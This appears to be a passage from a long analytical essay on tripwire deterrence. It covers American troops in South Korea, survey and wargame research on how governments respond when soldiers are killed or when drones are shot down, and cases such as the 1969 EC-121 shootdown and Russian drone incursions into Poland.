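After the 1953 armistice, the United States signed a defense treaty with South Korea and kept troops there, this time in the path of an invasion. Seoul is only about 50 kilometers from the border. American infantry held positions in the valleys between the city and the border, and until 1991 American soldiers also patrolled a stretch of the demilitarized zone, the four-kilometer-wide strip between the two Koreas.

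American troops posted at the Demilitarized Zone were exposed to small clashes as well as to a large attack. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a dispute over pruning a tree inside the zone. The United States sent engineers back to cut the tree down, with infantry, helicopters and bombers in support, and North Korea did not interfere. The deaths forced a response, but the US government chose one far short of war.

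Presidents have repeatedly tried to reduce the number of American troops in Korea. Richard Nixon withdrew one of the two remaining divisions in 1971, about 20,000 soldiers. Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw the rest of the ground combat troops but keep the air force there, which would have preserved much of the firepower while removing most of the Americans an invading army would have had to fight. Supporters argued that South Korea could defend itself on the ground and that the United States should be able to choose whether to enter another Korean war. Opponents pointed out that North Korea had invaded in 1950, a year after American troops withdrew. Carter suspended the plan in 1979, after American intelligence had sharply raised its estimate of the size of the North Korean army.

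The move south began with agreements in the early 2000s. American forces gave up most of their bases in and north of Seoul, and in 2018 their headquarters moved to Camp Humphreys, about 60 kilometers south of the capital, according to The Korea Times' *US military confirms inactivation of Apache helicopter squadron in S. Korea* (2026). An artillery brigade stayed north of Seoul. The United States argued that units out of range of most North Korean artillery would survive the first hours of a war and fight better afterwards. Some South Koreans objected that the move removed the tripwire. Others suspected that Washington wanted its soldiers out of range so that it could bomb the North's nuclear sites with less fear of retaliation.

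### Numbers and policy in late 2026

The number of American personnel assigned to South Korea fell to 22,332 on 30 September 2026, the lowest since the Pentagon's records began in 2008 (Hwang 2026, *Under Trump, US troop assignments rise elsewhere but fall in Korea*). About 6,000 rotational troops, who come with their units for a limited tour, bring the total close to the 28,500 that the two governments agreed in 2008 to maintain. Of the five countries that host the most American troops, South Korea is the only one where assigned numbers have fallen during Donald Trump's second term.

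General Xavier Brunson, who commands the American forces in Korea, defended the rotations in December. He argues that capabilities and readiness matter more than troop numbers, and that rotation could give Washington more options in defending its ally (Hwang 2026, *US troop rotations amid 'strategic flexibility' push offer Seoul stronger deterrence*). More options may help in fighting a war, but a hand-tying signal works by taking options away. Rotation also makes leaving easier, because a government has to order a permanent unit home but can shrink a rotational force by not sending the next unit.

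In August the two countries shortened their annual exercise and scaled back its field training after Trump ordered a cut in American participation (Lee and Kim, *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*, 2026). The commander of the US Eighth Army said in October that his troops must be ready to deploy outside the peninsula. The Trump administration wants South Korea to take primary responsibility for deterring the North, according to The Korea Times' *US troops in S. Korea must be ready for missions beyond peninsula* (2026). In November the American command confirmed that an Apache helicopter squadron with hundreds of personnel had shut down at Camp Humphreys, and said this was modernization that did not change its commitment.

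The two governments are also negotiating the transfer of wartime operational control to South Korea. Currently, an American general would command the combined forces of both countries in a war. This ties the United States to the conflict from the beginning, whether or not any Americans have died, and a transfer to a South Korean general would loosen that tie. The allies have set no target year for the transfer, and *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (Bahk, 2026) reports that they have postponed their annual defense meeting until early 2027.

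### Why distance from the border matters

A tripwire works only if the attack reaches it. Write q for the chance, in the attacker's estimate, that its attack would kill American soldiers. In the worked example those deaths raise the probability of an American response from 0.1 to 0.6, so the attacker now expects

p = 0.1 + 0.5q,

which passes the deterrence threshold of 0.25 when q is above 0.3.

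When American infantry stood on the roads to Seoul, q was close to 1 for any drive on the capital. Now that most of the soldiers are at Camp Humphreys, roughly 100 kilometers from the border, q is still high for an attempt to conquer the whole country or an attack that opens with missiles on American bases, but it can be close to zero for the seizure of an island or a strip of land near the border. In 2010 North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island with no American garrison, and killed four people. The United States responded by sending an aircraft carrier to exercise with the South Korean navy.

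Distance from the border also gives the American government time to decide whether to fight. Soldiers in the invader's path would be fighting before officials in Washington could meet, while those farther south could wait for orders to move forward. American civilians in Seoul would still be in danger, and their deaths might create some of the same pressure to fight, though the government could also respond to the danger by evacuating them.

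In return, the units in the south are harder to destroy at the start of a war, which helps deterrence by denial. How much they add is uncertain. The 28,500 Americans serve alongside about 450,000 South Korean troops, making them roughly one in seventeen of the defenders, down from one in four in early 1949. In a 2021 report cited by Poast and Reiter, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called the American force "modest" and thought North Korea would be most tempted to attack if it believed it could win in seven days, before reinforcements arrived. By Poast and Reiter's own standard, deterrence by denial depends mostly on the South Koreans.

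South Korea's plans to replace some of its border guards with machines do not change q, because the guards at the fence are already South Korean. An automated fence with an American brigade ten kilometers behind it would commit the United States more firmly than a fully manned fence with the Americans at Camp Humphreys. A fence that held for a day or two would give the troops at Camp Humphreys time to move north, but it would also give Washington more time to decide against sending them.

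## What publics and allies do when soldiers are at risk

The worked example assumes that the deaths of a garrison raise a, the cost to the guarantor's government of staying out of the war, from 0 to 5. Political scientists have tried to measure this hostage effect by describing attacks to people and asking how their government should respond. Actual attacks that killed American soldiers abroad give a rough check on the answers.

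### Surveys about garrisons

Political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward described their first experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay, and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied fifteen features of the scenarios, including the number of American troops in the victim's country. This let them separate the effect of troops from the effect of a treaty, which is hard to do with real cases because countries with an American garrison usually have a treaty too.

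| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervening, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the country | No troops | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops | No troops | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty | No treaty | About +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
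| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

Given the statistical uncertainty, a garrison and a treaty had similarly small effects on support for war. A 3-point shift creates a majority for war only if support is already between 47 and 50 percent. The size of the garrison made no visible difference, which fits the idea that a token force can be as effective as a large one. But forecasts of failure or heavy losses reduced support far more than any garrison raised it, and a new Korean war would come with both kinds of forecast.

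The troops in these scenarios were in the country, but nobody had attacked them. The experiment therefore measured the effect of their presence but not of their deaths, which are the core of Schelling's argument. Musgrave and Ward acknowledged this and called a test with a direct attack the next step.

In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward ran two experiments in which hypothetical attackers struck American troops overseas. Earlier research had found that casualties during a war reduce support for it, so they needed to explain why the first deaths might raise support instead. They considered that people might worry their country will look weak if it does not respond (reputation), or might want the killers to suffer (revenge). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern looked more like revenge.

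The result is worse for tripwires than its size alone suggests, because a government can satisfy a demand for revenge with a few nights of air strikes and leave the ally's territory in enemy hands. A public that cared about reputation would have more reason to insist on getting the territory back.

Musgrave and Ward published their research as *The Tripwire Effect* in *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that published a book in 1996 opposing the American tripwire in Korea, presented their work as showing that reliance on tripwires is "misguided". Musgrave and Ward had concluded more cautiously in 2021 that confidence in tripwires should be lower until there is more research.

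Their results may also understate the reaction to a massacre. In a 2017 study, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined Iranian attack that killed about 2,400 American military personnel. A desire for revenge was a key reason respondents would support a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians. NATO's battle groups in the Baltic states had about 1,200 soldiers each when the alliance set them up, so losing one could mean hundreds of deaths in a few days. It is hard to say which of the two studies such a loss would resemble.

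### Disapproval of leaders who back down

The quantity a is what a leader loses by ignoring the deaths, not public support for a war. Two other experiments come closer to measuring it. Michael Tomz, an American political scientist, had people read about a country that attacked its neighbor and an American president who threatened to push the invaders out but did not. Respondents disapproved of the president more if they also read that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns ran a similar test in Britain. In their scenario, terrorists were holding British soldiers captive, and the prime minister promised to act but never did. Disapproval was higher when the scenario included the deaths of four British combat pilots.

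Both results suggest that a is above zero. But in both scenarios the leader had made a public threat, so the deaths came on top of a broken promise. A tripwire has to work even when the promise is weak or vague, and these experiments do not show how voters would treat a leader who had never made a promise. Voters who dislike a retreat may dislike a long war even more, and a leader would compare the two.

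### Deaths that did not lead to a wider war

In October 1941 German submarines torpedoed two American destroyers in the Atlantic, the *Kearny* and the *Reuben James*, killing 126 Americans. The United States was helping to protect British supplies but had not entered the war. The deaths caused no public outrage and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, although he had told the navy in September to shoot at German submarines on sight. Naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The country went to war in December, after Japan killed about 2,400 Americans at Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war.

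In October 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen from a peacekeeping force at their barracks in Beirut. President Reagan said American forces would stay, then pulled them out a few months later. Ten years later, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. President Clinton sent reinforcements but also announced that American forces would leave within six months. Neither president faced a public backlash for withdrawing. Poast and Reiter add Afghanistan, which the United States left in 2021 even though it was suffering few casualties by then.

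Lebanon and Somalia are weaker evidence against tripwires than they look because no treaty ally was being invaded, and few Americans could have said what a larger war would be for. In the worked example, this corresponds to a low v, the value of the ally. If v is 1, the probability of a response is only 0.1 even with a garrison whose deaths are worth the full 5, the same as with no garrison when v is 6. These cases show that soldiers' deaths do not create a commitment where almost none existed, but they are less relevant to Poland or South Korea, where v is higher. The destroyers are a better comparison because American interests in the Atlantic were large, and the deaths still did not bring the country into the war.

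Killing soldiers can even make a government leave sooner. In January 1994 an informant told the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda that extremists planned to kill some of the Belgians in his force so that Belgium would withdraw. In April they killed ten, and Belgium withdrew, as they had predicted.

Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 also wrongly expected a democracy to prefer peace to a costly war, as Poast and Reiter point out. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the garrison was a few dozen British marines. The Argentine troops had orders not to kill them, and killed none in the landing. Britain sent a fleet without the deaths that are supposed to force a government to respond, so its decision must have come from the value it put on the islands and on not being pushed out of them. But the orders also show that Argentine planners thought British deaths would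 make things worse for Argentina.

A tripwire can fail even if the public would want to fight, because the attacker may wrongly believe it would not. In 2018 a senior Chinese admiral said that taking casualties was what the United States feared most. An attacker who thinks this way will not be deterred by a small garrison and may see it as a weak point.

### Why the leader's choice may matter more

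Survey respondents usually read about an attack and answer immediately, without anyone interpreting it for them. In a real crisis, the president speaks within hours, often before most people have an opinion. Rachel Stein, who has studied revenge and support for war, argues that leaders have to activate the public's desire for revenge with the right speech, and that vengeful publics do not force reluctant leaders into war. Other surveys have found that what presidents say can also remove much of the disapproval they would face for abandoning a threat.

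A garrison then gives a better argument to a president who wants to fight, and Musgrave and Ward leave open the possibility that it also makes congressional authorization easier to get. It does less to constrain a president who wants to stay out. Fearon's hand-tying signal requires that constraint, because a signal that helps only willing leaders does not make unwilling ones more likely to fight.

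Leaders also worry about how foreign governments will interpret their actions. A president might fight after losing a brigade because of what Moscow or Beijing would conclude from inaction, regardless of the polls. Truman intervened in Korea in 1950 for this kind of reason. Surveys of voters cannot measure that motive, so experiments on the public could find a small effect even if the effect on policy is large. An attacker trying to estimate p would learn more from the president's past decisions than from polls.

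### Slack's case for tripwires

Slack's 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, gives one of the fullest defenses of the tripwire outside the nuclear setting. Slack, an Air Force officer, argues that killing a country's soldiers in an open attack inflames nationalism there and forces its government to fight, and that attackers understand this without being told because every modern state is nationalist. Slack adds that a garrison deters only if the guarantor can send enough forces after the first battle to deny the attacker its territorial aims or trap it in a long war.

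Slack listed the confrontations in which a tripwire force faced a specific threat of attack, sorted them by whether there was a tripwire and whether the guarantor could escalate, and studied three places in detail. Because the aim was to build a theory, the cases show how a tripwire might work but not how often it does.

Chad is the most useful of the three because the French force there changed so much. French troops intervened in 1978 and left in 1980, and by the end of that year Libyan troops had helped one side in Chad's civil war take the capital. When Libya and its Chadian allies pushed south again in 1983, France sent about 3,000 soldiers and warned them not to cross a line it had drawn across the desert. The main Libyan forces stayed north of it. In 1984 both countries agreed to leave, but only France did. Libyan-backed forces attacked across the line in early 1986, and France returned,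 mostly with aircraft. On the whole, Libya advanced when the French were away and stopped when they returned. Since the French presence changed more than Libya's ambitions did, Chad is better evidence than a single success like Berlin.

It is still hard to tell whether Libya feared French deaths or French firepower. Jets can badly damage a column in open desert, so the 1983 French force raised d, the chance that an attack fails, as well as p. It was more like the 20,000 Americans in Korea in early 1949 than the advisers there in 1950. When Chadian rebels allied with Libya shot down a French jet in January 1984 and killed its pilot, France moved its line about 100 kilometers north but did not go to war with Libya.

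Cyprus is Slack's example of a failed tripwire. Britain had guaranteed the island's independence by treaty and kept thousands of troops at two bases there, but Turkey invaded in July 1974 and launched a second offensive in August. Slack attributes the failure to Britain's inability to escalate. Turkey also had no need to attack the British bases, so q, the chance that its invasion would kill the guarantor's soldiers, was close to zero. Either explanation would be enough to account for the failure, so the case is not evidence for one over the other.

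In the Taiwan Strait the tripwires were American ships and aircraft, which could move. During the 1958 crisis, Chinese artillery tried to cut off Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island near the Chinese coast. When American warships began to escort the supply convoys, Mao ordered his gunners to fire on the Taiwanese ships but avoid the American ones. This fits the theory's prediction that attackers will try not to kill the guarantor's men, and it is evidence of an attacker's behavior, which opinion surveys cannot provide. Mao may have been thinking more of American nuclear weapons than of American nationalism. The shelling of the island also continued, which fits Slack's claim that tripwires deter conventional war but leave attackers free to use methods short of it.

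Slack's claims and the survey results could both be true. Musgrave and Ward measured how the American public would react, but a tripwire's deterrent effect depends on the reaction the attacker expects. If attackers overestimate the power of nationalism, tripwires will deter better than the surveys suggest, at least until an attack shows how the public actually reacts.

Statistical comparisons of countries do not settle this either. *Being There*, a working paper on military presence, reports that guarantors are more likely to deter attacks on an ally when they station a substantial share of their forces in its territory. But a substantial share of a large army can affect the fighting as well as signal commitment, so this finding supports Poast and Reiter at least as much as Slack.

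### What reassures allies

Allies need more convincing than attackers do. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, said it took only 5 percent credibility to deter the Soviet Union but 95 percent to reassure the allies. In the worked example, a p of 0.3 deters the attacker but would hardly reassure an ally, because the guarantor would fail to intervene 70 percent of the time.

The presence of soldiers does not remove all doubt about whether their country will respond to an attack. 38 North's *Public Perceptions About What the US Would Do if North Korea Invaded* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey in which nearly a quarter of Americans expected their country to do nothing if the North invaded the South, despite the American garrison there. South Koreans were more confident that they would at least get weapons and intelligence.

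Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Rethinking Reassurance*, argued that allies judge a guarantor on both its resolve and its capability, meaning whether its forces could win. A token deployment shows resolve but hardly changes the military balance, so it does little for an ally that fears a quick defeat. They proposed that the United States rely more on armed drones, air defenses and missile ships in eastern Europe, with forces ready to reinforce quickly from existing bases. Allies might worry that a risk-averse president would pull soldiers out in a crisis, and unmanned weapons would give that president less reason to leave. They conceded that a permanent American base would be the ideal signal of commitment, because it would be hard to withdraw quickly and would add fighting power. But they argued against building one in Poland because it would expose American forces to quick destruction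 and meet political objections from Russia, from other NATO members and at home. They also doubted that it would convince smaller allies such as Estonia.

Their evidence in 2018 came from conversations with former senior officials from the Baltic states, who said that both American "skin in the game" and advanced weapons raised their confidence. A former Estonian undersecretary of defense said that such weapons improve "the effectiveness of tripwire forces", which supports using them alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. Officials from small countries also have an interest in getting as much equipment as possible. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg returned to the role of capabilities in *Trivial Tripwires?*, a later journal article.

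Their worry about withdrawal is reasonable. As Good Authority noted in an article on President Biden's efforts to reassure Europe, American troop levels are stable in most years but can change fast, and Biden had to cancel Trump's plan to take 12,000 soldiers out of Germany. But a drone is easy to leave in place because nobody dies when it is lost, and for the same reason its loss is easy to ignore.

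### What is lost by replacing soldiers with machines

The larger the hostage effect, the more a guarantor gives up by replacing its soldiers with machines. In the worked example, the replacement lowers p from 0.6 to 0.15 if soldiers' deaths are worth 5. If the deaths are worth only 1, which is closer to Musgrave and Ward's view, p falls only from 0.2 to 0.15, and the attacker goes ahead against either soldiers or machines unless the defense has a good chance of holding. The required chance, d, rises from 0.29 to 0.44. A well-armed automated line could plausibly make up that difference, since a token garrison is not expected to stop an attack.

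A modest hostage effect can still deter an attacker who is nearly indifferent about attacking. With deaths worth 2, a garrison raises p to 0.3, just above the threshold of 0.25, and replacing it with machines lowers p below the threshold. Anyone who cites the surveys as a reason to automate a border needs to be fairly sure that the garrison was not what kept p above the threshold.

The same numbers help to assess Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's argument about withdrawal. Suppose the machines always stay, and q is the probability that the soldiers are still there when the attack comes. If deaths are worth 5, soldiers produce a higher p than machines as long as q is above 0.1, so an ally would have to put the chance of withdrawal above 90% to favor machines. If deaths are worth 1, soldiers produce a higher p only if q is above 0.5, and an ally with doubts about the president might well put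 it lower.

The analysis above assumes a value of 0.5 for wrecked machines, and the surveys give some reason to think that value is low. If the modest reaction to attacks on soldiers is mostly a desire for revenge, little of it will carry over to equipment, because few people will want revenge for the loss of something like a camera mast. Concern for reputation could carry over, since a government can look weak if it ignores an attack on its property. Governments' reactions to lost drones give some indication of how much they care about looking weak in this way.

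## What states do when a drone is shot down

No guarantor has yet lost an unmanned outpost on an ally's border, so there is no record of how one would respond. The nearest equivalent is when a state shoots down another's drone, and the government that lost it has to decide how to respond to a deliberate attack on a machine. These incidents help to estimate a, the harm a government suffers by ignoring its losses. They are less useful for estimating v, the value of the ally, because shooting down a drone seldom takes any territory.

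### Seven teams and one shootdown

Erik Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment in the autumn of 2017 for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and former Air Force intelligence officer, also proposed with Blankenship that the United States rely more on unmanned weapons in eastern Europe. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations center and had 30 minutes to write a response for its commander.

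In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

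None of the four teams that had lost a drone proposed strikes. Their plans included a public condemnation, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the disputed region. All three teams that had lost a crew proposed strikes, and two of them also planned to send troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

The split is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the same three teams would have chosen strikes whichever version they read. There are 35 ways to pick the three teams that get the crewed version, and only one picks exactly those three, so the chance of this split is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. This is good evidence that the type of aircraft mattered but weak evidence of how much. If half of all such teams would call for strikes after losing a drone, all four teams would still choose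 restraint one time in 16.

The result would also have been weaker if one drone team had kept to its first plan. *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's (2019) doctoral dissertation, reports that the team first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force because it feared a strike would escalate the crisis. If it had chosen the strike, the probability that all three crewed teams would be among the four that chose strikes by chance alone would have been 4 in 35, or about 11 percent.

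The drone teams joked about their loss. One officer asked where to bury the survivors, and another player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But all four teams thought they had to do something, and they worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One player who noted that Katunia had destroyed "only material" still wanted to deter the next attack. This suggests that *a* is above zero for machines, though too low in this case to produce a strike.

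The teams that had lost a crew talked about the dead, never the price of the aircraft. "The gloves are off," an Army colonel said. Even so, they chose their targets to avoid a war. One team picked hangars because hitting them would probably kill few people. Another planned to hit a single missile launcher from inside Dakastan's airspace, and the third would attack only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. The four deaths led all three teams to use force, but none proposed anything like the general war that a tripwire is supposed to threaten.

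The players were also Americans facing a scripted opponent, with nothing real at stake, and they were advising a commander instead of answering to voters. Lin-Greenberg has not run the game with foreign officers. He told Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) that a retired senior Chinese officer had talked about drones and casualties much as American officers do, but one conversation is weak evidence.

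In another game, he asked players to plan a show of force after a rogue state tested a long-range missile, and offered them a B-2 bomber or an unmanned aircraft with similar abilities. Some teams chose the B-2 because a crew showed "skin in the game". Many wanted to send both, the B-2 to signal resolve and the unmanned aircraft to signal capability.

### What officers and the public would support

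Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 78 American officers and 1,609 members of the public. Respondents read that a rival had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a drone or a crewed U-2 whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They then chose one of five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

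| What happened | Officers choosing an airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike or a show of force | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% |
| Pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% |
| Pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% |
| Drone lost, nobody aboard | 21% | 37% | 8% |

The public column combines answers about a strong rival and a weak one. Each row for the officers is based on about 20 people, so the gap between 21 and 26 percent represents one officer. The public sample is much larger and shows a steady decline. Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern among 158 officers. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

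Attacking people therefore seems to matter even if none of them die. This helps the case for small garrisons, because an attacker who takes care to capture soldiers rather than kill them, as Argentina did in the Falklands, would not entirely escape the hostage effect. When Pakistan captured an Indian pilot in February 2019, for example, India's national security adviser reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan released the pilot before any took place.

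The officers' figures of 57 and 21 percent are close to the worked example's p of 0.6 for soldiers and 0.15 for machines, but mostly by coincidence. In that example the attacker loses 30 if the guarantor responds. A raid on one missile site would hurt the attacker far less, so a 57 percent chance of a raid would deter much less than a p of 0.6 does in the example.

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found a similar gap in a separate survey. Respondents considered a territorial dispute in which a rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft. Among 259 Americans, 64 percent said they would shoot down the rival's next military plane if the lost aircraft had a crew, but only 23 percent if it was a drone. Answers in the CNAS sample of 656 people with more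 knowledge of military affairs were very close to those of the American public.

Indian respondents in that survey were much more willing than others to escalate over a drone, and the difference between their responses to losing drones and crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. Horowitz and his colleagues thought this might reflect India's long experience of border clashes with Pakistan. People who had served in the military were also more willing to escalate after losing a drone. The loss of a machine may therefore matter more in a country used to fighting over its border, and to the people who give military advice. That would favor an automated line owned by a frontline state over one owned by a distant guarantor.

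### Comparable incidents

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. In November Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defenses to the Mediterranean, restricted tourism to Turkey and imposed sanctions. It did not attack Turkey itself, a NATO member. The two cases are a good comparison because they involved the same governments and happened a month apart, though Russia may have reacted more strongly to the jet partly because it was the second loss.

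Drone losses were easy to deny because no pilot was killed or captured. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge them, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. Unlike the plate-glass window to which Snyder compared tripwire forces, a drone can be destroyed quietly, and a government that wants to avoid a fight can often act as if nothing happened.

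In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that it would have made a big difference if somebody had been aboard. The lack of a crew evidently mattered more to him than the drone's price, although he had at first approved the strikes.

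On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Five days later the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Militias had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since the previous October, and the United States had responded with occasional, much smaller strikes. The three deaths therefore led to a much larger response. But the comparison with 2019 is looser than the Turkish one, because the president was different and the attacker was a militia, which is safer to bomb than Iran. The United States did not bomb Iran in either case, so the deaths in Jordan did not draw it into a war with the militia's backer.

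Israel's reaction to losing an F-16 in February 2018 resembles the survey answers about rescued pilots. The pilot survived, but Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defenses.

### Thirty-one deaths and no strike

On 15 April 1969 two North Korean fighters shot down an EC-121, a US Navy reconnaissance plane, in international airspace over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people aboard. It was the deadliest shootdown of an American reconnaissance plane during the Cold War, and the United States did not respond with a strike.

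President Nixon at first wanted to use force. "I have a feeling they're testing us," he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and his staff drafted a speech announcing an air attack. Morton Halperin, who worked on the National Security Council staff, told KPBS (2010) that Nixon had decided to bomb the base the fighters had come from and had ordered a carrier into range. Nixon then held a press conference, and many in Congress praised him for what they took as restraint. By Halperin's account, he gave up the plan after that.

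Other officials were worried about a second war in Asia while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that American forces in Korea had supplies for only 28 days of ground combat. The general commanding them warned that a strike could start a bloody war, and the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA opposed a strike or doubted that the country could handle the consequences. The day after the attack, a North Korean deputy foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador that his country would meet "retaliation with retaliation, and total war with total war", according to the Wilson Center's *The EC-121 Shoot Down and North Korea’s Coercive Theory of Victory*. Nixon sent a fleet to the Sea of Japan for about a week and resumed the reconnaissance flights with fighter escorts.

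Lin-Greenberg argues that Nixon would probably have ordered strikes if not for Vietnam, and that even sending the fleet was a far bigger response than a lost drone would have brought. Both claims are plausible, but a guarantor always has other commitments, and an attacker can act when they are heavy. In the terms of the worked example, Vietnam raised c, the cost of war, so the deaths may have raised a by the full 5 and still not have been enough to bring strikes.

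Kissinger later described the American response as "weak, indecisive and disorganized". *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, shows that officials spent the following months drawing up about 25 contingency plans, including limited nuclear strikes. They could not find a small strike that carried no risk of a large war. Kissinger expected that after another such attack Nixon would either do nothing or choose one of the most extreme plans.

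The American military also responded by putting fewer people on intelligence flights. Within a month of the shootdown, the Pentagon had approved a drone to collect the same kind of electronic intelligence, and it flew its first operational mission in February 1970. On some crewed flights, the Air Force moved the analysts to ground stations and left only the cockpit crew on board. By making these changes, the military deliberately weakened the hostage effect. A government that wants to be able to stay out of a war has good reason to replace exposed personnel with machines, and an attacker may interpret the replacement as a sign that the government wants that option.

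### Restraint and the temptation to shoot

The muted response to lost drones can keep a crisis from growing. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and the incident wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Dizikes (2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because the Soviet government would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion and the Americans would have ignored the loss.

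But if a government is unlikely to retaliate for a drone, its rivals have less reason to avoid shooting it down. Lin-Greenberg tested this by giving officers a scenario in which an enemy attack aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and not responding to the radio. Of the 39 told it was an Iranian-made Shahed drone, 20 would have shot it down, compared with 4 of the 39 told it was a crewed Su-25 jet. He therefore found that officers were five times as likely to shoot down an unmanned aircraft. The ratio is imprecise, since three more officers willing to fire on the jet would have brought it below three.

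Wargame teams facing the same choice looked for innocent explanations for the jet, such as a lost pilot, a defector or a broken radio. Teams facing the drone more often assumed an attack, and one team called shooting it down a "turkey shoot". A fighter pilot also gave a practical reason for skipping the usual steps: a drone has no pilot to notice warning shots.

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025), a book based on this research, argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force and to shoot at a rival's machines, but that the clashes that follow are less likely to escalate. The book describes the result as "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*).

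Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University has criticized Lin-Greenberg's book for not assessing whether more frequent but milder incidents mean more or less violence overall. Alnajar also notes that its evidence covers single incidents, while its policy advice treats drones as if they changed whole conflicts. The book's main case studies end in May 2022, before Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones shrink the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, but he omits this from his caveats when he suggests reconsidering limits on drone exports.

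Multiplying the share of survey respondents who would shoot down an aircraft by the share who would retaliate for losing one gives a rough estimate of the chance that an encounter leads to retaliation.

| Survey | Aircraft | Would shoot it down | Would retaliate for its loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg, officers | Drone | 51% | 21% | 11% |
| | Crewed | 10% | 57% | 6% |
| Lin-Greenberg, public | Drone | 36% | 8% | 3% |
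| | Crewed | 9% | 27% | 2% |
| CNAS, American public | Drone | 72% | 23% | 17% |
| | Crewed | 45% | 64% | 29% |

Retaliation means an airstrike on the missile site in Lin-Greenberg's surveys and shooting down the rival's next plane in the CNAS survey. Lin-Greenberg's rows for crewed aircraft assume that the pilot dies. The questions about shooting down an aircraft and about retaliating came from different scenarios, so the products of their results are only illustrative.

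Judging by the officers' answers, replacing crews with drones would roughly double the chance of a retaliatory strike, because the additional shootdowns would outweigh states' greater restraint in responding to them. The CNAS answers suggest the chance would fall, and Lin-Greenberg's public sample shows almost no difference. In all three sets of answers, drones get shot at more often. Whether drones reduce the risk of a larger conflict is much less certain than the wargames alone suggest.

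A tripwire has failed once somebody attacks it, even if its owner then keeps the crisis small, so an adversary's willingness to shoot matters more than how far the crisis escalates. Restraint after a shootdown therefore helps a government that mainly fears accidental war but hurts one that wants its outposts to deter attacks. The political scientist Amy Zegart has argued that drones can also make threats more believable by making them cheap to carry out.

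Russia's flights into NATO airspace follow a similar pattern. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down. Later that month three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat, according to Dizikes. The incidents differed in that the drones flew well inside Poland while the jets stayed near the edge of Estonia's airspace. But pilots fired only on the unmanned aircraft, as Lin-Greenberg's officers said they would, and Russia did not respond to the losses with force.

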